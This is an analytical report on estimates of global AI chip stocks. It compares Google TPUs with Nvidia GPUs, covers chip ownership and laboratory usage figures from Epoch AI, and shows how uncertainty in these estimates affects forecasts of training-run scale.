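In February 2026, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri wrote that Ironwood was comparable to the GB300 for inference but reached only about half its performance in training, according to Mint. He cited benchmarks without naming them. He supported the claim with an example he called anecdotal, in which a model that takes 35–50 days to train on the latest Nvidia GPUs would take about three months on TPUs. By those times, the TPUs would be 39–56% as fast as the GPUs, but the example does not include the model's name or the number of chips.

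The InferenceX results for inference broadly support UBS's figure when both vendors use 8-bit numbers, although the comparisons with the GB300 are per dollar and the per-chip figures cover only the B200 and B300. The DeepSeek-V3 results for training contradict UBS's figure, since Ironwood reached 80–90% of the GB300's speed. The reinforcement learning result is close to UBS's figure, but the systems differed too much in size for the test to confirm it.

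UBS may also have been right about the performance TPU customers could get in February. Google's own engineers achieved the MLPerf results nine months later, and a customer moving its training software from GPUs could easily get lower performance from the same chips.

### Utilisation and the size of a fleet

MLPerf doesn't report utilisation, but its times can be used to compare the two vendors' utilisation. If the GB300s ran at 45% of their 8-bit peak on DeepSeek-V3, with 8,192 chips in each system, the Ironwoods ran at about 44% of theirs. The equivalent figure for Ironwood is about 39% in the comparison of smaller systems. In the reinforcement learning test, it is about 25% if the GB200s ran at 45%.

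A gap as large as 30% against 45% is therefore possible for some work, and it can reverse a comparison between two fleets. Suppose one company has TPUs worth 4 million H100e and another has GPUs worth 5 million. Multiplying each total by its utilisation gives the computing power that the company actually gets:

| TPU utilisation | GPU utilisation | TPU fleet | GPU fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
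| 45% | 45% | 1.8 million | 2.25 million | GPUs 25% ahead |
| 45% | 30% | 1.8 million | 1.5 million | TPUs 20% ahead |
| 30% | 45% | 1.2 million | 2.25 million | GPUs 88% ahead |

Utilisation of 45% is 1.5 times utilisation of 30%. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs is also about 1.5 times the bottom, so uncertainty about utilisation can matter as much as uncertainty about the number of chips.

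Public tests are a poor guide to utilisation inside Google. They use open models, some of which have matrix sizes that waste part of a TPU, whereas Google can design its Gemini models to fit its own chips. Google's internal software is also more mature than the version it gives customers. Its TPUs may therefore reach higher utilisation on Gemini than in these tests, but laboratories that use Nvidia's GPUs also tune their models and software privately.

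## The combined totals, and who owns and uses the chips

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia had sold over 13 million of these H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The table compares each designer's share of the total with its sales in the last quarter of 2025, taken from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

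| Designer | H100e sold through 2025 | Share | H100e sold, October–December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 13 million | about 65% | 2.96 million | 66% |
| Google | almost 4 million | about 20% | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD, Amazon and Huawei | about 3 million | about 15% | 579,000 | 13% |

Epoch AI's ownership data end in December 2025, but its newer growth figures allow a rough update. All designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, they sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, and the cumulative total reached about 42 million by the end of September.

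On that path, the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter made up about 22% of all sales, the same share as in late 2025. TPUs made up only about 14% in the second quarter, so a single quarter's share can be misleading.

### Two growth rates

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the annual growth. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*), so the estimate describes the capacity of newly sold chips rather than the total accumulated capacity.

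In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The 3.3-fold estimate averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed, so 2.5-fold better describes current growth. Over two years, 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply quarterly sales by about 11, while 2.5-fold growth would multiply them by about 6.

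Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, and sales may only have paused between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026, the end of the last quarter Epoch AI could use.

### Nvidia's share of spending, chips and compute

Nvidia's share of the market depends on whether one counts dollars, chips or computing power. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data give these shares for the third quarter of 2024:

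| Designer | Spending | Chips | Peak 8-bit compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 80% | 47% | 61% |
| Google | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Amazon | 2% | 17% | 10% |
| AMD | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| Huawei | 6% | 5% | 3% |

These data predate the correction to the Trainium2 figure and include no price for Amazon's older chips. Using Epoch AI's later Trainium2 figure would raise Nvidia's share of compute by less than two percentage points.

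Prices explain most of the gap between spending and compute. Buyers paid about $27,700 for each H100e of Nvidia chips that quarter, while Google paid Broadcom about $11,500 for each H100e of TPUs. Nvidia's prices cover its engineers and its large profit margin. Google employs its own TPU designers, whose salaries are not part of what it pays Broadcom, so the spending column understates what TPUs cost Google.

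Google's share of chips is higher than its share of compute because 64% of its TPUs that quarter were v5es, each with only a fifth of the compute of an H100. Nvidia also sold a weak chip, the H20, which made up about a quarter of its units and 5% of its compute.

The gap between spending and compute was wider in 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue of $162.4 billion for its fiscal 2026 was about 13 times what Google spent on TPUs in roughly the same period. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped roughly 9 million H100e of computing power in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2024. Google received 3 million H100e of TPUs, about a third of Nvidia's total, so judging computing power by revenue would greatly underestimate Google.

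### Assigning Nvidia's chips to owners

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many companies, often through server makers. For most of 2025, however, it attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to one group of final customers, "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

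In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia began reporting a share for "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta, and put it at slightly over 50%. This was about the same as the share it had reported for the earlier, smaller group, so these companies' combined share must have fallen even though the reported figure was stable. Epoch AI lowered all five companies' shares for that quarter.

Epoch AI used analysts' estimates to divide the group's purchases among its members. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company through January 2025. Omdia estimated the number of GPUs each company bought in 2024, from 485,000 for Microsoft to 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI averaged the two sets and converted the result into shares of data-centre revenue.

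Analysts published less about 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the shares using capital expenditure. Because Microsoft and Meta depend mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, their Nvidia purchases should rise with their AI spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia purchases would have made up a smaller part of its capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed wrong during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

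| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | roughly 5% | 7–8% |

The 2025 shares of the four cloud companies add up to 46–47%, somewhat less than the half that Nvidia reported for most of the year. The lower shares in the final quarter may explain part of the difference.

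Epoch AI then converts revenue shares into chips. It leaves out the models Nvidia designed for China, which American hyperscalers had no reason to buy, and allows for volume discounts:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 5–10%, hyperscalers get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

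Epoch AI estimates xAI and CoreWeave separately because better evidence exists for them. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it starts from the two Colossus data centres in Memphis and estimates about 550,000 H100e. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and 850 MW of capacity a year later. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, it calculated that the installed chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, compared with the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

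About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips remains unassigned to any owner. Much of it probably belongs to smaller AI cloud companies. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects promoted by governments outside the United States, though companies own most of the chips in these projects too.

### Google's Nvidia purchases

Google's 9% is one of the less certain shares. Google's capital expenditure is little help in estimating it, because that spending also covers TPUs and the data centres that house them. In August 2024 Bloomberg's analysts put Google's share of Nvidia's revenue above Amazon's, but a few months later they reversed the order.

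Google may have bought fewer GPUs in 2025 as TPU production grew, or it may have needed more because, as one industry analyst claimed, it couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. Press reports put Google's orders for Blackwell systems at $10 billion or more, but customers cancelled or delayed some orders when early racks overheated. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Google's share was 5% or less, or as high as 15%.

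At 9%, Google received about 800,000 H100e from Nvidia in 2025. The figure would be about 450,000 at 5% and about 1.35 million at 15%. Either extreme would change Google's total of about 5 million H100e by only around 10%.

One of Epoch AI's comparisons is inconsistent with the ownership shares it reports. Epoch says xAI's 550,000 H100e is one-seventh to one-quarter of the Nvidia compute that each of the top four hyperscalers owns, which means each would own at least 2.2 million H100e. Microsoft does, but Google's and Amazon's shares imply that each owns only a little over half that amount.

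### Testing Google's lead

Epoch AI ranks Google first at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. The obvious rival is Microsoft, whose share of Nvidia's sales outside China comes to about 2.8 million H100e. AMD chips probably raise its total to about 3 million. The table shows roughly how different errors would change the comparison.

| Assumption | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 5.1 million | 3.0 million |
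| TPUs at the bottom of their 90% interval | 4.3 million | 3.0 million |
| Nvidia's total 15% higher | 5.3 million | 3.5 million |
| Google bought 5% of Nvidia's 2025 sales, and Microsoft bought the difference | 4.8 million | 3.4 million |
| TPUs overestimated as badly as Trainium2 was | 3.4 million | 3.0 million |

Google stays ahead in every row. Microsoft would lead only if two large errors coincided, for example if the TPU count were as wrong as the January Trainium2 estimate and Nvidia purchases attributed to Google were really Microsoft's. Low TPU utilisation alone would not put Microsoft ahead. If Google's TPUs ran at 30% of their peak and everyone's GPUs at 45%, Google would still get about 1.7 million H100e of actual work, against Microsoft's 1.35 million.

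The choice of unit casts more doubt on whether Google owns the most computing power. That claim is well supported for 8-bit speed but much weaker for 4-bit speed. Blackwell GPUs made up roughly 60% of Nvidia's computing power by the end of 2025, and they run two to three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit. If Microsoft's mix of GPUs was average and TPUs gain no speed from 4-bit numbers, Microsoft had 4.8 to 6.5 million H100e by 4-bit speed and Google had 5.8 to 6.6 million. Each company's higher figure assumes that all the Blackwells were B300s, in which case the two were almost level.

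### Overlapping ranges

Epoch AI warns that overlapping ranges for two Nvidia customers don't necessarily mean their ranking is uncertain, because an error in Nvidia's total shifts every customer's estimate in the same direction. For example, if Nvidia sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, and Microsoft bought 18–24% of them and Meta 10–16%, Microsoft would have 2.0 to 3.6 million and Meta 1.1 to 2.4 million. These ranges overlap, but Microsoft would have more whatever Nvidia's true total, because its lowest possible share (18%) is above Meta's highest (16%).

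A higher Nvidia total would add about twice as much to Microsoft's holdings as to Google's, so an error in that total only partly cancels when comparing the two. Errors in each company's estimated share of Nvidia's chips can also make the gap between them look larger or smaller than it is. Nvidia reports the large cloud companies' combined purchases, so if one of them bought less than Epoch AI estimates, the others probably bought more.

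Google could still be ahead even if its estimated range overlapped with Microsoft's. Microsoft's total could be larger only if the estimate for Google were too high and the estimate for Microsoft too low, or if one of them were very wrong. Both of the smaller errors are less likely to occur together than either is alone.

### Who uses the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent out much of it, and some also rent from others. Meta has contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, rents capacity to Google.

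In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of what five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

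The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of the world total. Other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and smaller developers used most of the rest. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between the laboratories and their products.

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, and Epoch AI converted the power into chips using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree closely for 2025, which is encouraging because they start from different facts, but for 2024 the cloud bill gave a median about 30% higher than the power figures.

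Anthropic's figure is weaker because it depends mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so the memo may understate Anthropic's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests the memo's figure is too high. If the two companies got the same computing power per dollar, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. That calculation could be too low, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its TPUs and Trainium chips are probably cheaper to rent than GPUs.

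Epoch AI's user data do not show how many TPUs Anthropic had. The model assigns about half of Anthropic's power to Trainium2 and treats the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs as one group, because the two are similarly energy-efficient. The assumed Trainium2 share hardly affects the total, since raising it from 20% to 80% would lower Anthropic's median by only 15%.

### Anthropic's TPU contracts

Google's total in the 2025 ownership data includes the TPUs that Anthropic rented. SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic is now buying some TPUs of its own under a contract for up to a million, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025.

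In March 2026, Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke of supplying Anthropic with 1 GW of TPUs that year. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 Ironwood chips, or 10–20% of 2026 TPU production. They would provide about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

If Anthropic's $21 billion of TPU orders cover that gigawatt, the same conversion implies that it is paying about $35,000 per TPU, the price Morgan Stanley used for complete systems. The orders would then be for far fewer chips than $21 billion would buy at the price of a bare Ironwood.

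A further agreement in April 2026 gives Anthropic about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. If the chips are Ironwoods, 3.5 GW would provide 4.9 million H100e, about as much as Google owned at the end of 2025. Google could own some or all of these chips even though Anthropic would use them.

Outside financing makes ownership even harder to define. Broadcom arranged for the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help pay for data-centre capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI. Millward reports that the first $35 billion, completed in June 2026, went towards Anthropic's 1 GW of capacity. If the investors hold legal title to the TPUs, Anthropic may control chips it doesn't legally own. Epoch AI's informal definition would still assign them to Anthropic.

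Estimates of Google's holdings after 2025 can no longer include every TPU. If Anthropic took ownership of 15% of the TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, Google gained 1.7 million H100e that quarter instead of 2 million.

### Omissions and overcounts

Some gaps in Epoch AI's data affect the world total, while others affect only how that total is divided. The table gives their rough sizes for the end of 2025.

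| Item | Effect on the total of 20 million H100e | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from other designers, including Meta, Microsoft and start-ups | Too low | Less than 10% of world compute, in Epoch AI's judgement |
| Retired chips | Too high | At most about 8%, if every chip sold before 2024 is gone |
| Delivered chips not yet running | Too high as a measure of working chips | About 11% to 40%, depending on the delay |
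| Chips smuggled to China | None, but assigned to the wrong owners | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The amount of compute in operation depends much more on the delay before new chips start working than on retirements. Retiring every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 would remove only about 1.6 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's data. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 made up 23% of the total, so a delay of one quarter would leave about 15.5 million H100e in operation at the end of the year. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's capacity allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, and a two-quarter delay would leave only about 12 million H100e in operation. CoreWeave probably needed only about five weeks to get chips running by late 2025, but it has a strong reason to hurry because it rents out GPUs.

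A delay would change the shares much less than the total. Both Nvidia and Google made about 25% of their cumulative sales in that last quarter, so an equal delay would reduce their working chips by similar proportions. Google's lead over Microsoft would shrink only if TPUs took much longer to install than GPUs.

Smuggled chips are already included in Nvidia's sales, so they don't add to the total, but they do increase China's share. Epoch AI attributes just over 5% of the world's compute to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, which would raise the share to between 8% and 9%. Trade records offer some support for smuggling on this scale. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion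 of exports to China.

Another Epoch AI dataset, published in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. It places about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% is close to the estimate of China's share that includes smuggled chips, though it measures location rather than ownership and covers a slightly different period. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres.

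## How the uncertainty affects forecasts of training scale

Forecasters use chip totals to predict how much computing power a company could put into training one model, and when. The calculation is the training formula, applied only to the chips that work on that run:

training compute (FLOP) = chips assigned to the run × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. One million H100 equivalents (H100e) running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation would yield:

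1,000,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about seven times the training compute of xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Which input matters most

The forecast is the product of its inputs, so a 20% error in the chip count changes it as much as a 20% error in utilisation. But outsiders know some inputs much better than others. The table gives plausible ranges for a large Google training run around the end of 2025, when the company owned about 5 million H100e.

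| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's chips in the run | 6.6% | 31% | 4.7 |
| Precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2 |
| Duration | 90 days | 180 days | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Google's TPUs, in H100e | 3.1 million | 4.5 million | 1.5 |

The low share is one campus the size of Council Bluffs, with 339,000 H100e, and the high share is all the compute that Google DeepMind used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the utilisation range as typical for large distributed runs. The run would be about 45 times as large with every input at its high value as with every input at its low value. Knowing the exact number of TPUs would reduce this ratio only to about 31.

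The share of a company's chips used in its largest training run has the widest range, partly because chips in one run exchange data constantly, so the company can use only those with fast enough links between them. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast* that OpenAI had the equivalent of 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024. He thought its largest run could use only about 100,000 of them, because OpenAI rented from at least three providers and probably couldn't link their data centres well enough.

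A laboratory also needs chips for other work. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 most of the research and development compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Dean assumed that training runs took 40%.

Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a training run that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit precision can reach twice the FLOP in the same time on the same hardware.

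Converting TPUs to H100e can also cause an error of a factor of two. A TPU v4 is 28% as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, but it counts as only 0.14 H100e because it is no faster at 8 bits. Multiplying its H100e by the H100's 16-bit speed would therefore give half the correct training compute.

### Errors in months

When the stock of chips is growing quickly, an error in its size is equivalent to an error in time:

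months = 12 × log(error factor) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

For example, if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and an estimate is twice the true figure, the stock will reach the estimated size about seven months later than the estimate implies.

| Error in the stock | At 3.3-fold annual growth | At 2.5-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Factor of 1.8 | 5.9 months | 7.7 months |
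| Factor of 2 | 7.0 months | 9.1 months |
| Factor of 10 | 23 months | 30 months |

The 3.3-fold rate is the average since 2022, and 2.5-fold is closer to recent sales growth. When growth is slower, the same error shifts a forecast by more time, because the missing chips take longer to add.

An error in a chip estimate matters to a forecast only as much as it changes the quantity being forecast. If Epoch AI's TPU estimate were 1.8 times too high, as its Trainium2 estimate was, the estimated world total would fall from 20 million to about 18.2 million H100e, a difference of about one month's growth.

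### World totals, company rankings and first runs

In a long-range forecast, the growth rate matters far more than the starting count because an error in the growth rate compounds every year, while a 20% error in the stock at the end of 2025 is still a 20% error in 2030. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the stock by about 390, four times as much as the factor of about 98 from 2.5-fold growth. The 90% interval for the 3.3-fold estimate runs from 2.7 to 4.1, and forecasts using its two ends would differ by a factor of eight after five years.

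The same errors can greatly affect comparisons between companies. The Trainium2 error added about 740,000 H100e, less than 4% of the world total, or about 11 days of growth at the 3.3-fold rate. But it would have raised Amazon's total from roughly 2.1 million to 2.9 million H100e, almost level with Microsoft's 3.0 million.

It is even less certain which of the two laboratories that used the most compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was ahead. Epoch AI's median estimate was 10% higher for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. It also estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate OpenAI's lead equalled less than a month of growth. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and each range is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that Google DeepMind was ahead.

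Uncertainty about a laboratory's compute also affects the date when it could first carry out a run of a given size. A run of 10^28 FLOP would need about 2.9 million H100e for 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Suppose that Google DeepMind can put a quarter of its chips into one run and that its compute triples every year. The date then depends on how much it had at the end of 2025:

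| Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 | First possible start of a 10^28 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 2.55 million H100e (top of the 90% interval) | May 2027 |
| 1.58 million H100e (median) | October 2027 |
| 1.01 million H100e (bottom of the 90% interval) | March 2028 |

Uncertainty about the laboratory's compute alone shifts the forecast date by ten months. If the laboratory could use only an eighth of its chips instead of a quarter, every date would be almost eight months later.

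### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The table compares Dean's figures with those from Epoch AI's sales data and later totals.

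| Quantity, in H100e | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales in 2023 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| Other designers' sales in 2023 | 0.8 million, mostly TPUs | 0.2 million, TPUs only |
| All sales in 2024 | 5 million | just over 5 million |
| World stock, end of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |

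Dean estimated Nvidia's 2023 sales well but not Google's. He assumed that Nvidia made up about 60% of the market and that TPUs made up most of the rest, so he estimated more than 400,000 H100e of TPUs, over twice Epoch AI's figure. The missing chip designers don't explain the gap, since Epoch AI believes they accounted for less than 10% of production.

The gap would be wider if Epoch AI's figure included only chips that meet Dean's definition of an AI chip, which requires a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's. This would exclude the TPU v5e, which has a TPP of about 3,100 and made up about 80% of the TPU compute that Epoch AI estimates for 2023.

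Dean's figures for Google were much more accurate by 2024. He estimated that the company added 1 million H100e that year, including Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI's data imply almost the same total, with about 730,000 H100e from TPUs and 270,000 from Nvidia chips.

His world total for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two larger errors partly cancelled out. He overestimated the stock at the end of 2024 and expected it to roughly double in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. The growth error matters more because new sales quickly outnumber old chips, which makes the starting error less important every year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock passed his end-2026 forecast of 40 million H100e in September 2026 and will reach 100 million around September 2027, about four months ahead of his forecast.

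The comparison makes Dean's forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because he measured H100e by TPP and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. A B300 counts as 3.8 H100e by TPP and 2.5 by 8-bit speed, so the actual 2025 total would be higher if measured by TPP.

His forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than his forecast for the world total. He expected Microsoft to add 2.4 million H100e in 2025 and Google to add 2.2 million. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that Google added about 3.8 million, roughly twice as many as Microsoft.

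The price of TPUs explains much of this difference. Dean calculated that Google spent $22,000 on AI servers for each H100e it added in 2024, while Microsoft spent $39,000. For 2025 he assumed $20,000 and $23,000, which shrank Google's advantage from $17,000 to $3,000. If he had kept Google's proportional advantage the same, Google would have paid about $13,000 per H100e, and the $44 billion he expected it to spend would have bought 3.4 million H100e.

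### From world totals to training runs

To forecast training runs, Dean multiplies the world stock by the leading company's share and by the part of its compute that goes to training. His second model, Agent-1, trains from July 2025 to February 2026:

18 million H100e × 9% × 40% = about 650,000 H100e

Running these for seven or eight months at 30% utilisation gives 3.6 to 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which matches his figure of 4 × 10^27. However, one of his charts assumes 40% utilisation, which would raise the result by a third.

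The leading company's compute is the best-supported part of this calculation. Nine per cent of 18 million H100e is 1.6 million, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI later estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Dean's forecast that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027 may also prove accurate, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

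An error in the world total needn't affect a near-term forecast for one company. Dean used OpenAI's reported costs to estimate its compute at 460,000 H100e, then divided by his world total to get a share of about 5%. With a world total of 6.7 million instead of 8.5 million, the share would have been about 7%, and multiplying that share by the smaller total would still have given 460,000. The world total matters more for later years, when the forecast depends on how fast the stock grows.

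Estimating the size of one training run is much harder than estimating a company's fleet. Dean's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 was only 19% above Epoch AI's later figure of 386,000 H100e. From that estimate, he inferred that OpenAI had done a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's largest estimate for an OpenAI model is about a fifth of that, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes this estimate as low-precision and gives no figure for several other OpenAI models, so Dean may still have been right.

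Other forecasters have reused Dean's totals. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates each world region's share of AI compute, draws heavily on his projections, so agreement between the two forecasts on the world total would not be independent evidence that the total is right.

### GATE's tenfold range

Forecasts of AI's economic effects can often tolerate large errors in chip totals. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of how automation could affect the economy, assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year of compute was available to run AI systems at the start of 2025, but allows for anything from 10^27 to 10^29.

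Earlier estimates of the world's chips implied a capacity of about 10^29 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year. Epoch AI lowered this to 10^28 for GATE's default because users could not apply all of that theoretical capacity to AI. The later estimate of 6.7 million H100e gives a peak of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP a year at 16-bit precision, in the middle of the earlier estimates. At 40% utilisation, those chips would provide about 8 × 10^28 FLOP a year, eight times GATE's default but still within its range.

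If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold error moves a forecast by almost two years in either direction, so correcting a 20% error in the chip count would make little difference. Other inputs are even less certain. For example, GATE's range for the compute needed to replace a worker on the easiest tasks is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a year, a factor of 10,000.

GATE's starting figure for the largest training run has a narrower range, but it soon proved too low. The model uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the start of 2025, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released that February, used more than twice the top of that range. The 5 × 10^25 figure is also an outside estimate, of the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

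### Assuming Nvidia's share

Some forecasters estimate total AI compute by dividing Nvidia's estimated output by its market share, rather than adding up all the vendors' chips. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses this method to forecast how many AI systems might have traits that could give them moral importance, such as stable goals and personalities.

He started from a report that Nvidia had sold 3.5 million Blackwell chips. He assumed that these made up 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia made up 80% of the world's:

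3.5 million ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.80 = 5.8 million Blackwell equivalents

If Nvidia's share were 60%, the result would be 7.8 million. Assuming 80% instead lowers the world total by a quarter, equivalent to about three months of growth at the 3.3-fold rate. Nvidia accounted for about 80% of spending on AI chips in late 2024 but only about 61% of their 8-bit computing power, so a forecaster who uses its share of spending will underestimate the compute from other companies' chips.

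Other parts of the calculation could matter more. Shiller rounded 5.8 million down to about 5 million, which lowered the total by another 14%. The 3.5 million figure also resembles Nvidia's order count from early 2025, which may have counted each chip's two dies separately. If so, the number of complete chips would be half as large. His table lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 2 × 10^15 operations per second, about twice the dense rating, so using it to calculate the size of a training run would roughly double the result.

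None of this changes his conclusions much. He writes that his "chief uncertainties lie elsewhere". His scenarios for the world's computing capacity in 2050 differ by a factor of about 30,000, and the share he allots to digital minds ranges from 0.001% to 10%. But the same shortcut would work poorly for comparing Google with Nvidia's customers, because using it means assuming how much compute lies outside Nvidia, which is what the comparison is supposed to find out.

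### Estimating the compute of models trained on TPUs

Forecasters need to know the training compute of past models to test their predictions, and developers used to make it easier to calculate. OpenAI, for example, reported that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 running for about 2,500 days. Epoch AI multiplied this time by the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

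Outsiders can also calculate training compute without knowing the hardware. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer publishes both numbers, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

When Google publishes neither set of details for a Gemini model, outsiders have to rely on its test scores or guess how much of Google's fleet took part. Epoch AI's review of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes four of Google's main language models:

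| Model | Training compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Probably over 10^25 FLOP | Performance and Google DeepMind's resources |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably over 10^25 FLOP | Performance and Google DeepMind's resources |

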